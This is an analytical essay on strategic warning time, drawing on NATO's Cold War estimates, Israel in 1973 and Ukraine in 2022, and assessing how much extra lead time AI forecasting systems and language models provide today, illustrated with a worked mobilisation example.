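Better sensors could have provided little of this time. The agencies already expected to notice the preparations within a day or two, so instant detection would have gained no more than that. Almost all of NATO's lead time was the time the Pact needed to get ready. To gain much more, NATO would have had to learn of the attack before the preparations began, but the agencies thought Soviet leaders might not make their final decision until hours before attacking, in which case there would have been no final decision to detect that early.

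The CIA update gives three reasons for the longer warning times: Soviet planners now rated NATO's forces more highly, American analysts understood Soviet mobilisation better, and the Soviet army had changed its peacetime readiness. The Soviet Union was also withdrawing six tank divisions from Eastern Europe and half of its tanks there, so it would have to bring more under-strength divisions from its own territory before it could attack.

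Part of the increase also came from including training for newly mobilised units. The 1984 estimate for a three-front attack, 10 to 12 days, was the realistic figure rather than the minimum, and it left out this training. For the same attack in 1989, before the cuts, the National Intelligence Council gives 7 to 14 days without training and 14 to 21 days with enough training for offensive combat. A Soviet government in a hurry could have skipped the training, although the agencies thought it would consider this highly risky.

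NATO may have spent years preparing for a faster attack than the Warsaw Pact could make. The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Unable to Launch Quick Attack, Secret U.S. Study Finds* describes a classified study for the US defence secretary, which found that the Pact had been unable to launch a massive attack quickly "for the past several years". The study put the most likely warning time at 33 to 44 days. Western forces had been kept at high readiness throughout the decade for fear of an attack without prior mobilisation or after only two weeks of it, but the study treated both scenarios as outdated.

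In 1984 the agencies also acknowledged a problem with using a single figure for warning time. They had measured from a "cold start", with the Pact at its normal peacetime readiness, but they thought a real war would follow weeks or months of tension in which the Pact gradually raised its readiness. NATO would then get its first ambiguous signs much earlier and its final, clearer warning later. The lead time therefore depends on whether a government is willing to act on the ambiguous signs or waits for the clearer warning.

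### Israel in October 1973

*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) reports that Israel's planners assumed Egypt's preparations would give them 48 hours of unambiguous warning, enough to call up reservists and move them to the border. The illustrative army also needs 48 hours.

Prime Minister Golda Meir saw how much depended on this assumption. The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir* (2020) recounts that she knew thin Israeli forces faced Egyptian and Syrian armies at full strength, and that she asked how much time a warning on the Egyptian front would give. Military intelligence assured her that the notice would be more than tactical. Others thought they could manage with less than 48 hours' notice. Ynetnews quotes a pre-war assurance that Israel would do very well with 24 hours' notice and a little preparation.

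The warning that persuaded the government came at 3:50 a.m. on 6 October, after the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, met a highly placed Egyptian source, Ashraf Marwan, in London. According to the Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*, Marwan gave a 99% chance that Egypt and Syria would attack together that evening. They attacked just before 2 p.m. Israel had planned for 48 hours' notice but got about ten, and it lost some of those hours because it expected the attack in the evening. The government called up part of the reserves that morning, though it had planned to do so at least two days before a war.

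There had been earlier signs. Egypt had been buying aircraft and missiles since late 1972, and about a week before the war it called up four divisions of reservists. But Egypt had held exercises near the Suez Canal every year since the late 1960s, so Israeli analysts were used to seeing troops there. Egypt also announced that it was releasing 20,000 of the reservists. Copple argues that Egypt only had to create enough doubt to delay Israel's call-up by two days, not hide its preparations completely.

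Israeli intelligence was also watching the wrong indicator. It expected Egypt to open any war by bombing Israeli airfields, so Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, monitored Egypt's air force and concluded that it wasn't ready. But Egypt had decided that it would lose too many aircraft in such a raid and planned to send ground forces across the canal instead. The choice of indicator rested on a fixed belief, known as the "preconception". In the usual account, as described by Shalom (2024), this was the belief that Egypt was unlikely to attack because it knew that Israel was stronger and feared a crushing defeat. *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025) blames Zeira for stubbornly blocking mobilisation.

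On the morning of 5 October, five of the six senior analysts covering Egypt and Syria in Zeira's research division thought war was certain or highly likely, but Israel's political and military leaders didn't know this. Zeira still rated war extremely unlikely. Despite this, David Elazar, the chief of staff, put the regular army on high alert that day, but he didn't call up the reserves.

Ten hours were too few to mobilise but enough to launch an air strike. Elazar proposed striking first, as Israel had done in June 1967. INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* explains that Meir and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, refused because of the diplomatic risk. The Jewish Chronicle's *Yom Kippur War 50 years on* specifies that they wanted no confusion about who had started the war. At 10:15 that morning, Meir promised the American ambassador that Israel would not strike first, "although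 it would make the situation much easier for us", according to the timeline in Mosaic's *Remembering and Understanding the Yom Kippur War* (2014).

With a 99% chance of attack and no time to mobilise, the illustrative state would strike first. Israel was right to wait only if striking first would have been nearly as bad for it as suffering the attack. Losing foreign support could have made a strike that bad. But Israel's leaders, who believed by that morning that war was coming, also underestimated the danger of being unprepared. According to INSS, Elazar and Dayan both misjudged the risk that the regular army would struggle to hold until the reserves arrived.

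If Marwan's message had come two days earlier, Israel would probably have mobilised in time, since it started calling up reservists within hours of hearing from him. More of the earlier, ambiguous evidence would probably have helped much less. Kipnis (2023) doubts that intelligence was even the problem. He argues that the war did not surprise Israel's leaders and that their political conduct beforehand mattered more. He also cites Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, who told Meir afterwards that the war could have been prevented during 1973. If Kipnis is right, two more days might have made less difference than it first appears, because the leaders had political reasons for holding back.

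### Ukraine in 2022

American and British intelligence warned their governments of a Russian attack on Ukraine three months in advance, according to Copple. Later signs were more specific. Large forces moved towards the border from central and western Russia, and field hospitals appeared near it in the final days. The invasion began on 24 February.

The US government also shared the warning unusually widely. In a Cipher Brief essay, a former US intelligence officer describes how the CIA's director flew to Moscow to confront the Russians with it, while officials declassified intelligence at a pace and volume rarely seen before. Copple writes that the invasion still caught Germany and France off guard because they refused to believe that Vladimir Putin was serious. Western governments had begun planning sanctions, but they imposed the most important ones and substantially increased arms deliveries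 only after Russian troops had crossed the border.

Ukraine's government played down the danger in public. President Volodymyr Zelensky said afterwards that spreading the warnings would have cost the country $7 billion a month. Ukraine called up some reservists two days before the invasion and ordered general mobilisation only on the day it began. It moved many of its aircraft and mobile air defences away from their usual sites shortly before the first missiles hit, and most survived the opening strikes.

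Ukraine and its allies had enough lead time. Their three months of warning were more than twenty times as long as the 96-hour evacuation, the slowest step in the illustrative example. A fourth month of the same warning would probably have changed little.

Some late responses were reasonable, however. A threat of sanctions can deter an invasion only if the sanctions aren't already in force, so there was a reason to hold them back. Moving air defences late gives the enemy less time to find their new positions. If the Ukrainian air force had dispersed in December, Russia could have updated its list of targets by February. The case for waiting is weaker for weapons, because they take time to deliver and soldiers have to learn to use them. It is also weaker for mobilisation, although an early call-up would have been costly and might have given Russia a pretext.

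The essayist was by then running intelligence for a large company. His team predicted the invasion to within 24 hours, and the company moved people out of the region beforehand. He presents this as proof that organisations can act on a correct warning. But moving staff is cheap and easy to reverse, and it does not alarm Russia or frighten a country's investors, so the company needed much less certainty to act than Zelensky did.

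### Detection or belief

Richard Betts, a political scientist who studied surprise attacks, argued in *Surprise Despite Warning* (1980) that the main problem is usually that leaders disbelieve a warning or respond too slowly, not that they lack one. Recent writers broadly agree. A former intelligence officer writing in The Cipher Brief calls correct but unused intelligence the "Warning Paradox" and says analysis is rarely the bottleneck.

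Copple uses four steps from the strategist Thomas Mahnken that make the claim easier to test. An intelligence service first has to observe what the enemy is doing. Analysts then have to interpret it correctly, leaders have to decide to act, and the action has to be the right one. In 2022, the first two steps worked in Washington and London, and the failures came in the later ones. In 1973, Israel saw Egypt's army assembling but misread it, so both the second and third steps failed.

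In her other cases, warning also failed after the first step. At Pearl Harbor in 1941, radar operators detected the Japanese aircraft about an hour before the attack, and the officer on duty took them for American bombers. The US Navy had issued a war warning ten days earlier, but the army's intelligence staff in Hawaii never received it. Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's plan for the October 2023 attack, but officials dismissed it as "aspirational" 14 months before the attack.

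But detection and belief are harder to separate than the slogan suggests. Marwan's message was detection, and it changed the Israeli government's mind within hours. If Zeira had watched the forces that would cross the canal as closely as he watched the airfields, his analysts might have persuaded him sooner. Better evidence can fix a failure of belief, but it couldn't fix one that came from Meir's concern for Israel's diplomatic position or Zelensky's for the economy.

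Both authors also have reasons to favour their explanation. One spent a career in intelligence and may be quick to blame the people who received it. Copple wants military planners to stop counting on unambiguous warning, and she picked cases where relying on it ended badly.

Leaders may have good personal reasons to hesitate, as The Cipher Brief's essay points out. A leader who acts on a false alarm takes the blame alone, but shares the blame for a missed attack with predecessors and colleagues. In the illustrative example, suppose that a false alarm adds 12 in blame to the 6 for mobilising. The leader will then wait until the probability of attack exceeds 18/72, or 0.25, although the state would do best to mobilise at 0.1.

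That hesitation uses up lead time. Suppose the mean lead time is 72 hours when the probability reaches 0.1, and the evidence takes another 24 hours to raise it to 0.25. The leader then gives the order with an average of only 48 hours left. The chance of finishing the mobilisation falls from 98% to 50%, and the expected loss per attack rises from 47.4 to 76.0. A warning system can make up for this only if it delivers convincing evidence a day sooner. If only the first faint signs arrive sooner, the leader will still act too late.

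Doubting a warning is sometimes correct. The CIA text of 1984 reviews two earlier crises, and the agencies' warnings were more insistent in the one that didn't end in an invasion. They issued four formal alerts about Soviet intervention in Poland in 1980 and another in April 1981, when they wrote that Soviet forces could intervene "with little further warning". The Soviet army never invaded. In 1979, the agencies had issued two alerts suggesting that the Soviet Union might be willing to intervene in Afghanistan, and a third on 25 December correctly reporting that an invasion had probably begun.

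Poland also shows why a few famous cases can't establish how often governments wrongly ignore warnings. Historians study 1973 and 2022 because the attacks came, which also makes the warnings look obvious in hindsight. When a government prepares and its rival backs down, the warning can look like a false alarm, and nobody can be sure that it wasn't one. NATO's estimates were never tested. To measure how often disbelief keeps governments from acting, a researcher would need a full list of warnings, including those not followed by an attack, and a record of what leaders did about each. The three cases show that months of correct warning don't guarantee a response, but they don't show that governments usually fail to respond.

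### When early warning invites delay

A long lead time can encourage a government to put off acting, because waiting another week does little harm when an attack seems months away. But nobody knows which week is the last safe one, so a government can keep waiting, with good reason each week, until it has no time left. Some governments may have done this before the invasion of Ukraine, but disbelief in the warning would have produced the same delay, and the record described here isn't enough to tell which was the cause.

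The agencies that wrote the 1984 estimate chose to warn early, even though their first warnings would be tentative, because leaders could then take inexpensive steps that might still head off the crisis. Later warnings would be firmer, but the available responses would cost more and some opportunities would be gone. The agencies also expected leaders to resist early warnings, because precautions might look hostile and mobilising for a war that never came would be expensive and politically damaging. Governments tend to wait for proof when they have no inexpensive, discreet steps ready.

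A state can also use up extra warning time before any crisis starts, because expecting more notice gives it less reason to keep its forces ready. By August 1990, US planners expected one to two years' warning of a Soviet attack once Soviet troops had left Eastern Europe. Eighteen months earlier, NATO had planned on as little as 14 days. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Year's Warning of Potential Soviet Attack* (1990) reports that the Pentagon was considering "cadre divisions", which would have only a small core of officers and sergeants in peacetime. They would be cheaper than full divisions but would take about a year to prepare for combat.

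One to two years' notice would leave a margin of zero to one year for readying a cadre division. With only one year's notice, the government would have to start filling the division at the first sign of danger, when the evidence was weakest. The saving could still be worthwhile if war had become very unlikely, and budget pressure was also pushing the Pentagon toward cadre divisions. Officials stressed that they had decided nothing, so the plan shows how longer warning can lead a state to keep forces that take longer to ready, but not that it did so here.

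Gradual changes could also shorten the warning. The Pact's preparation time depended partly on how strong it thought NATO was. In their 1989 update, the agencies cautioned that if NATO cut its forces unilaterally, Soviet planners might decide they needed fewer divisions to win. They could then prepare an attack more quickly, and NATO would have less notice.

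## How much extra warning does AI provide today?

AI can improve a state's margin by getting evidence to decision-makers sooner, which lengthens the lead time, or by helping them check a warning and choose what to do, which shortens the response time. There is little public evidence for either gain, and many of the best-known figures come from the companies and military commands that build or use the systems.

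### Where AI can save time

Intelligence agencies collect much more than their staff can read. Intercepted messages may wait days for a translator, and satellite images may wait as long for an analyst. Software can process both on arrival, which adds lead time, but no more than the length of the wait. For NATO in the 1980s, the gain would have been two days at most. The gain could be larger in regions that analysts seldom watch, where evidence can go unread for weeks.

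Software can also find things that analysts would have missed. The Star's *US intelligence agencies’ embrace of generative AI* (2024) describes a project on Chinese fentanyl trafficking that found twice as many suspicious companies as human analysts working alone, and 400% more people. Those figures measure coverage rather than warning time.

Anomaly detection learns what is normal for a place, such as the number of vehicles at a base, and flags departures from it. Forecasting models combine many indicators into a probability. Either one adds useful lead time only if it gives a government reason to act sooner. In the illustrative example, the estimated probability of attack has to pass 0.1, the threshold for mobilising, earlier than it would have on the analysts' judgement alone. A model that raises the estimate from 0.01 to 0.05 a month early may be statistically sound, but the state still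 shouldn't mobilise because the estimate is below the threshold.

After a shock such as a leader's sudden death, a language model can draft a set of possible outcomes within minutes. This shortens only the part of the response time spent thinking. Suppose that checking and deciding take 6 of the 48 hours in the illustrative example, and that software cuts them to 1. The response time falls to 43 hours, which saves 4.8 per attack at a mean lead time of 60 hours. Instant decisions would shorten the response by only one more hour, because calling up and moving troops takes the other 42.

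### What a 2025 study found

In the fullest public assessment, *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (April 2025), Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy reviewed three years of research and interviewed officials, academics and company staff in the United States and Britain, mostly in late 2024. They don't give the number of interviews, and many of their claims rest on one or two. They wrote the paper for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American non-profit that promotes US competitiveness in AI, and for the security centre of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI.

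They concluded that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. The models they examined differ mainly in how far ahead they look and how specific they are:

- Some models score countries for political instability, years ahead. A few developers claim to forecast conflict risk two years out. But policymakers hardly need a model to tell them that Niger is less stable than Denmark.
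- Others forecast the outcome of an event that everyone expects, such as an election. The study's summary table gives these a window of months, while its text suggests weeks.
- The most specific models predict where something will happen, such as where troops will go next. They work days to weeks ahead, often a week or less, and developers currently aim them at closely watched places such as Ukraine and the Taiwan Strait.

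Each of these windows is the period a forecast covers, not the lead time before an attack. If a model gives a country a 20% chance of being attacked within two years, and the risk is spread evenly, the chance of an attack in any given fortnight is about 0.4%, far below the 10% that would justify mobilising the illustrative army. A forecast like this can justify preparations that last for the whole two years, such as building shelters or training more reservists, but a government can't use it to decide when to call the reservists up.

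Balakrishnan and colleagues identify two main obstacles. The first is scarce data. Weather forecasters can learn about cyclones from ordinary storms, which are common and well recorded, but wars are rare and researchers have recorded them inconsistently. Most datasets hold dozens or at best hundreds of cases, while Balakrishnan and colleagues call for tens of thousands. Models trained on so few cases tend to predict wars that resemble the last one.

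The other obstacle is that wars and revolutions can depend on one person's decision. No model would have been tracking the Tunisian fruit seller who set himself on fire and triggered the Arab Spring. Leaders attract far more attention, but even that doesn't always reveal when they decide. The CIA learned a great deal about Russia's plans for Ukraine, yet Taipei Times (2026) reports that it never established when Vladimir Putin made up his mind. Some of its analysts later settled on the first half of 2020 as most likely. Training data can't include a reliable date for the decision, because even the CIA can only estimate it in hindsight.

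The study therefore recommends using AI more narrowly, to track the conditions that make conflict more likely and, after a shock, to work out what could happen next.

| Phase | Main work | Staff | Start-up cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collect and standardise data on conflicts | 40–300 | under $10 million | $10–60 million |
| 2 | Run many separate models for analysts to compare | 1,200–1,300 | $220–560 million | $240–460 million |
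| 3 | Build a single simulation of how conflicts start | 400–600 | $520–1,060 million | $80–120 million |

The team estimated these costs by analogy, matching each phase to an organisation that seemed comparable in a 2019 Congressional Budget Office estimate for new American military space organisations. If the workforce grew to the size of a whole military department, the start-up cost could reach $3.2 billion. The table also seems to leave out computing, which could be the largest expense. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite industry forecasts that training a frontier model could cost $10 billion by 2026, and warn that even $100 billion computing clusters might not be enough for the third phase.

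The team set out to compare costs with benefits but found the technology too undeveloped for a conventional analysis. The paper doesn't estimate how many hours or days of warning the money would buy, so readers can't work out the programme's marginal value from it. It argues that even a slightly earlier alert can let a government act before an event rather than after it, and that this matters more as adversaries invest in AI. An earlier alert makes that difference only when it raises the margin from below zero to zero or above. The programme's second phase doesn't aim for accuracy. One academic told the team that the models need only provoke analysts to think.

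### Northern Command's extra days

The most quoted claim about lead time comes from General Glen VanHerck, then head of US Northern Command, which defends North America. In July 2021 he told reporters that AI let his staff see a rival's moves earlier: "I'm talking not minutes and hours, I'm talking days." He was describing the Global Information Dominance Experiments, a series of trials that combined data from all 11 US combatant commands.

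The series began in December 2020 with what NORTHCOM calls a digital table-top exercise. The third trial, held from 8 to 15 July 2021, simulated a powerful rival threatening supply routes such as the Panama Canal, according to the Department of Defense's *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (2021). Real forces took part, but they responded to simulated threats (The Watch, 2021).

The transcript, *NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing* (2021), explains where the extra days of warning came from. Software counts the cars in a parking lot at a site of interest, learns the average and raises an alert when the number changes. Analysts then point a satellite at the site for a closer look. VanHerck stressed that none of the data was new, and he doubted that the technology was new. Analysts might previously have left an image unexamined, but software now processed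 it within minutes. About 98% of the data from the radars guarding the continent's northern approaches had also gone unanalysed.

The extra warning therefore equaled the time the images would otherwise have waited in the backlog. An agency that already reads its images promptly would gain much less, and Northern Command could get this benefit only once. VanHerck said that his staff had been monitoring sites in this way for more than a year, so his claim may rest on more than the July trial. But much of the trial is classified, and he did not say how many alerts were false alarms. Leaders also tend to delay acting on faint, early signs such as a full parking lot, so an alert helps them only if the second look quickly produces convincing evidence.

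The experiments also shortened response times. Defense One's *AI Gives ‘Days of Advanced’ Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment* (2021) reports that the commander's decision cycle shrank from days to minutes in some instances. Some of the other time savings are small. Under the existing system, as Air & Space Forces Magazine describes it, relaying a warning through a regional headquarters to VanHerck's took minutes, which a shared display would save. Those minutes matter a great deal when the warning is of an incoming missile, but hardly at all when it is of an approaching army.

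### Raven Sentry and Rhombus Power

Raven Sentry was an American system for predicting insurgent attacks in Afghanistan. The Decoder's *AI warning system Raven Sentry* quotes Colonel Thomas Spahr of the US Army from an article in The Economist. He said the system was 70% accurate by October 2020, about as accurate as human analysts but much faster, and was still improving when it shut down in 2021.

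The value of the 70% figure for warning depends on what it is a percentage of. If 70% of the system's alarms preceded an attack, the alarms were excellent and would justify much more than the illustrative mobilisation. But suppose insurgents attacked a district on one day in thirty, and the system was right on 70% of the days with an attack and 70% of the days without one. Only about 7% of its alarms would then precede an attack, too few to justify mobilising. In that district, a forecaster who never predicted an attack would have been right on 97% of days.

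Analysts in Afghanistan could accept either meaning because they used the alarms mainly to decide where to point spy satellites and which communications to intercept. A wasted satellite pass does far less harm than a wasted mobilisation, so a much lower probability is enough to justify redirecting a satellite. The speed was also useful because an earlier alarm left more time to check it.

The best-known prediction of a full-scale war comes from Rhombus Power, a Californian company. The Star's article credits it with predicting Russia's invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with 80% certainty. Its chief executive, Anshu Roy, told The National (*Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion*, 2023) that his team had used years of data and details as fine as local business transactions.

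An 80% forecast that comes true is not much evidence by itself. If a company's 80% forecasts are sound, about one in five should be wrong, and outsiders can check that only with a full list of its forecasts. Even if Rhombus's forecast is taken at face value, it gave only about a month more warning than American and British intelligence, which gave about three months' notice of the invasion. Governments made poor use of those three months, and a company's forecast from unclassified data would probably not have changed that. According to The Decoder, however, a source in British Defence Intelligence thought that algorithms like those developed since Raven Sentry would have made the months before the invasion "much easier".

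The two successes are less independent than they look. Gradient Consulting, which represents Rhombus, says that Rhombus built Raven Sentry. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite both cases as showing the "clear advantages" AI could bring, though they call the Ukraine forecast only "reportedly accurate". In the month their study came out, SCSP (2025) announced Rhombus as the lead sponsor of its annual AI exhibition. These ties don't make the claims false, but a government deciding whether to buy such a system should ask to see the dated forecasts.

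### Conflict forecasts in 2026

Academic forecasters publish their predictions in advance, so anyone can check them. The best known come from the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) runs with Uppsala University. The system predicts monthly deaths in armed conflicts up to 36 months ahead (PRIO, *VIEWS*). For 2026, PRIO expected the most battle deaths in Ukraine, at about 28,300, followed by Palestine and Israel, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria.

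All five already had serious armed conflicts. AllMind's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026*, a summary of the same forecast, adds Ethiopia, Somalia, Syria, Yemen and Burkina Faso as places with more than about 1,000 expected deaths. Iran is on neither list, but the United States and Israel attacked it on 28 February 2026. This shows that a three-year forecast window doesn't guarantee even three months' notice of a new war, though one miss doesn't discredit a system that is cautious by design and mostly projects existing wars forward.

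The UN Development Programme has adopted VIEWS, and Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk there, described the same weakness to The Economist (*Cloudy, with a chance of revolt*, 2026). His team finds only three publicly available models useful, and only where fighting has already begun. He considers all models unreliable for predicting the start of a new conflict.

One of the three is the Conflict Alert System (CAST) from ACLED, a non-profit that records political violence around the world. Each week, it forecasts the number of violent events in each province over the next six four-week periods, according to ACLED's *CAST methodology*. As an example of its precision, The Economist reports that it correctly predicted two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings in the Brazilian state of Ceará for July 2023. But criminal gangs had already been fighting there. ACLED's chief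 data scientist, Katayoun Kishi, says that past conflict is the best predictor of conflict, which makes a first attack harder to predict.

Older research is a little more encouraging. In 2019, Mueller and Rauh trained a model on 3.8 million newspaper articles and found that it could forecast even outbreaks in countries without recent violence, which are the hard cases. Scognamillo may still be right that such forecasts are unreliable in practice. A model that can distinguish countries with a 5% risk from those with a 0.5% risk provides useful information, but 19 in 20 of its warnings will be false alarms. That is accurate enough to justify sending a mediator, but not mobilizing an army. It is also much better than the forecast in a PRIO study published in 2011. According to MIT Technology Review, that study gave Syria, where civil war began that March, less than a 0.05% chance of violence.

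AI seems to do better at predicting what follows a shock, one of the two tasks Balakrishnan and colleagues recommended. On 1 April 2026, the International Organisation for Migration forecast that drought, flooding or violence would force 304,362 people in Somalia to leave home within three months. Less than three weeks later, one of its data scientists told The Economist that the figure might be only a few percent off. An aid agency can use such notice to move food and tents, which doesn't alarm anyone.

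RAND, an American research organisation, finished a more ambitious system in February 2026. When The Economist asked it about Iran, it estimated a 20% chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of the year, which was higher than many experts' estimates. The system used no classified intelligence, and nobody vetted the result as they would for a government client. RAND's head of prediction technology calls the system "the better crystal ball", but a single forecast can't confirm that.

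### Language models against skilled forecasters

General-purpose language models have improved much faster than specialised conflict models appear to have. The main test of their forecasting is ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Both give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, so the systems can't have learned the answers in training. ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better.

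The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that superforecasters led by 0.017 points, or about a year of AI progress, and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. Several systems had probably done so by July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first named system to rank above superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms, which often call for judgement about one-off events. Many systems also seem to be ahead of superforecasters on questions that ForecastBench generates automatically from data such as share prices and ACLED's event counts.

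Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison sets new AI systems against predictions superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the outcome, but the institute acknowledges the same problem and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. In spring 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* also pointed to a clear human lead on market questions, with a score of 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI, but the July results have superseded those figures.

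Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a less favourable result from the forecasting site Metaculus. In May 2026, AI was approaching the accuracy of ordinary users' combined forecast but remained well behind the site's professionals. Together, the results suggest that the best systems forecast about as well as very good human forecasters on many questions. Only some of those questions concern wars, and fewer concern surprise attacks.

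### Accuracy and lead time

None of these tests measures lead time. Each gives the forecaster a question and a date, then scores the forecaster's probability. An intelligence service has to come up with the question itself, and part of the warning has already happened by the time somebody writes "Will Russia invade Ukraine by March?"

On market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price. *The copier line* compared 527 forecasters with the price they saw and found that 442 did worse and none demonstrably did better. A system can therefore match superforecasters by staying close to the market price, which a government could get without AI.

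Researchers usually treat the timing of forecasts as a nuisance. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) used data from two forecasting contests and, for one, dropped every forecast made in the week before the outcome, because forecasting gets easier as the outcome approaches. In its ForecastBench data, people had seven days to answer, while language models received the questions 24 hours before the deadline. The models could therefore use later news than someone who answered on the first day. Both choices make sense in a study of accuracy, but a study of warning would need to record when each forecaster first saw the danger.

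A more accurate forecaster can still warn later than a less accurate one. In the illustrative example, suppose that two systems each forecast the probability of an attack 72 hours and 48 hours before it happens. System A gives 0.09 and then 0.70, and system B gives 0.12 and then 0.60. A has the better (lower) average Brier score, 0.46 against 0.47, but B passes the mobilisation threshold of 0.1 a day earlier. If B's average lead time is 72 hours and A's is 48, a state that relies on B finishes mobilising 98% of the time and loses 47.4 per attack, while one that relies on A finishes half the time and loses 76.0.

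*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), a study of the war with Iran, is the closest thing to a test on a real attack. The study gave language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, news published before each of 11 moments in the crisis. The first was 27 February, the day before the strikes. The models' forecasts generally included American strikes as a serious prospect, and some included the argument that the United States had sent too large a force to withdraw without losing credibility. GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave weight to reports of progress in the talks then under way in Geneva and assigned a higher probability to continued pressure without war, while Claude's forecast was that the build-up had gone too far for that.

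Li and colleagues say they did not design the study as a forecasting benchmark, and they chose the moments and questions after the war had started. The safeguard against hindsight may also have failed, because one of Claude's answers for 28 February discusses Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment as Iran's supreme leader, which the paper's timeline dates to 3 March. A warning on 27 February would have come at most a day or so before the strikes, too late for anyone who needed 48 hours to prepare.

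Their material could support a better test, because the news articles go back to 1 February. A researcher could ask each model the same question for every day of that month and note when its probability first passed 0.1, 0.25 or any other threshold for action. Comparing those dates with when human forecasters passed the same thresholds would give the extra lead time in days. The test would also have to include crises that ended without an attack, because otherwise a model that always gave high probabilities would appear to provide the most warning.

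## What happens to the worth of warning when the rival adopts AI too?

Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that a slightly earlier alert gives a government "an edge that becomes more vital as adversaries also invest heavily in AI". They give no calculation or example to support this one-sentence claim, which could mean that each extra hour of warning becomes worth more (marginal worth) or that the whole warning system does (total worth). In the illustrative example, the marginal worth rises and then collapses as the rival improves, while the total worth per attack falls throughout.

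### Six more hours as warning shrinks

The army in the example saves 60 if it finishes mobilising before the attack, and mobilising takes 48 hours. Lead time has a standard deviation of 12 hours. Suppose the rival's AI cuts the mean lead time from 60 hours to 48, then to 24 and 12.

| Mean lead time (hours) | Chance that mobilisation finishes | Loss prevented per attack | Total worth after paying for mobilisation | Extra loss prevented by six more hours |
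|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 84% | 50.5 | 44.5 | 5.5 |
| 48 | 50% | 30.0 | 24.0 | 11.5 |
| 24 | 2% | 1.4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |

*Illustrative example. Mobilising costs 6. With a mean of 24 hours or less, the state does best not to mobilise, so the total worth is zero.*

The loss that warning prevents falls from about 50 to 30, then to 1.4, and then to almost nothing. Six more hours of warning are worth twice as much at a mean of 48 hours as at 60, because many more attacks come just before the army is ready. At a mean of 24 hours, most attacks come about a day too soon, so six more hours are rarely enough.

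Even the 2.6 in the table overstates the value of the extra warning. Six more hours raise the mean warning time from 24 hours to only 30, and mobilising becomes worthwhile only at about 33, so a sensible state would gain nothing from the extra six.

The claim about marginal worth is therefore right over a limited range. When the mean warning time is between about 32 and 60 hours, six more hours are worth more than they were at 60, once the cost of mobilising is included. The claim fits best for a state that used to have plenty of warning. With a mean of 84 hours, such a state would gain only 0.07 from six more hours, but it would gain 5.5 from them if the rival had cut the mean by a full day.

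The total worth might not fall if the attacks changed too. AI might make a surprise attack more destructive, so that mobilising in time saved more, but at a mean of 48 hours the saving would have to rise from 60 to 101 to keep the total at 44.5. The rival might also attack more often once surprise became easier. If its chance of attacking in a given year rose from 2% to 4% as the mean fell from 60 hours to 48, the system's worth per year would rise slightly, from 0.89 to 0.96. The state would still be much worse off, because its expected loss per year would rise from 1.1 to 3.0.

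### A rival that prepares faster

Most of a defender's lead time comes from the time the attacker spends preparing, as it did for NATO in the 1980s. Suppose the rival's visible preparations take 72 hours and analysts need 12 hours to notice and report them, leaving 60 hours of lead time. If the rival cuts its preparations to 48 hours, the lead time falls to 36 hours. If the defender then uses AI to detect the preparations instantly, the lead time rises only to 48 hours, because there is nothing to see before the preparations start. The rival can take away much more time than the defender can recover by analyzing its data faster.

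But AI alone may not speed up an attacker much. Planners can use it to write orders and loading schedules faster, but ships and trains still take as long to move. In the best-documented recent case, Taiwan, warning time has shrunk more because of where China keeps its forces and how often it exercises them than because of AI.

Taiwanese defence officials say in OODA Loop's *China improves ability to launch sudden attack on Taiwan, officials say* that China continuously trains amphibious troops near the ports they would leave from and keeps helicopter and airborne units at constant readiness. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who heads the US Indo-Pacific Command, said that China's summer exercise grew from one brigade in 2021 to six in 2022 and 42 in 2024, when it also involved 150 naval vessels. In Defense One's *China is rehearsing for war, Indo-Pacific commander says* (2025), he warned that the "fig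 leaf of an exercise" could disguise an attack, and suggested AI as a very effective way to spot one.

In March 2025 Wellington Koo, Taiwan's defence minister, told reporters that China might turn an exercise into an attack faster than Taiwan had assumed (The Washington Times, 2025). In June 2026 he told legislators that warning time was shrinking (ABC Color, *Taiwán afirma que el tiempo de alerta ante un posible ataque chino*, 2026). He gave no number of hours or days in either statement. His government wanted a bigger defence budget, which the opposition was resisting, so he had a reason to stress the danger.

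Chinese warplane flights into Taiwan's air defence identification zone, a common measure of the pressure on Taiwan, rose from fewer than ten a month in 2020 to more than 245 a month in 2025. Zhang (2026), in *Why PLA jet sorties near Taiwan dropped to a 3-year low*, reports that China then halved its air missions in the first half of 2026 and sent more coastguard patrols. A sudden increase in flights would now stand out more, but the patrols could make unusual activity at sea harder to notice, so the drop in flights doesn't necessarily give Taiwan more warning.

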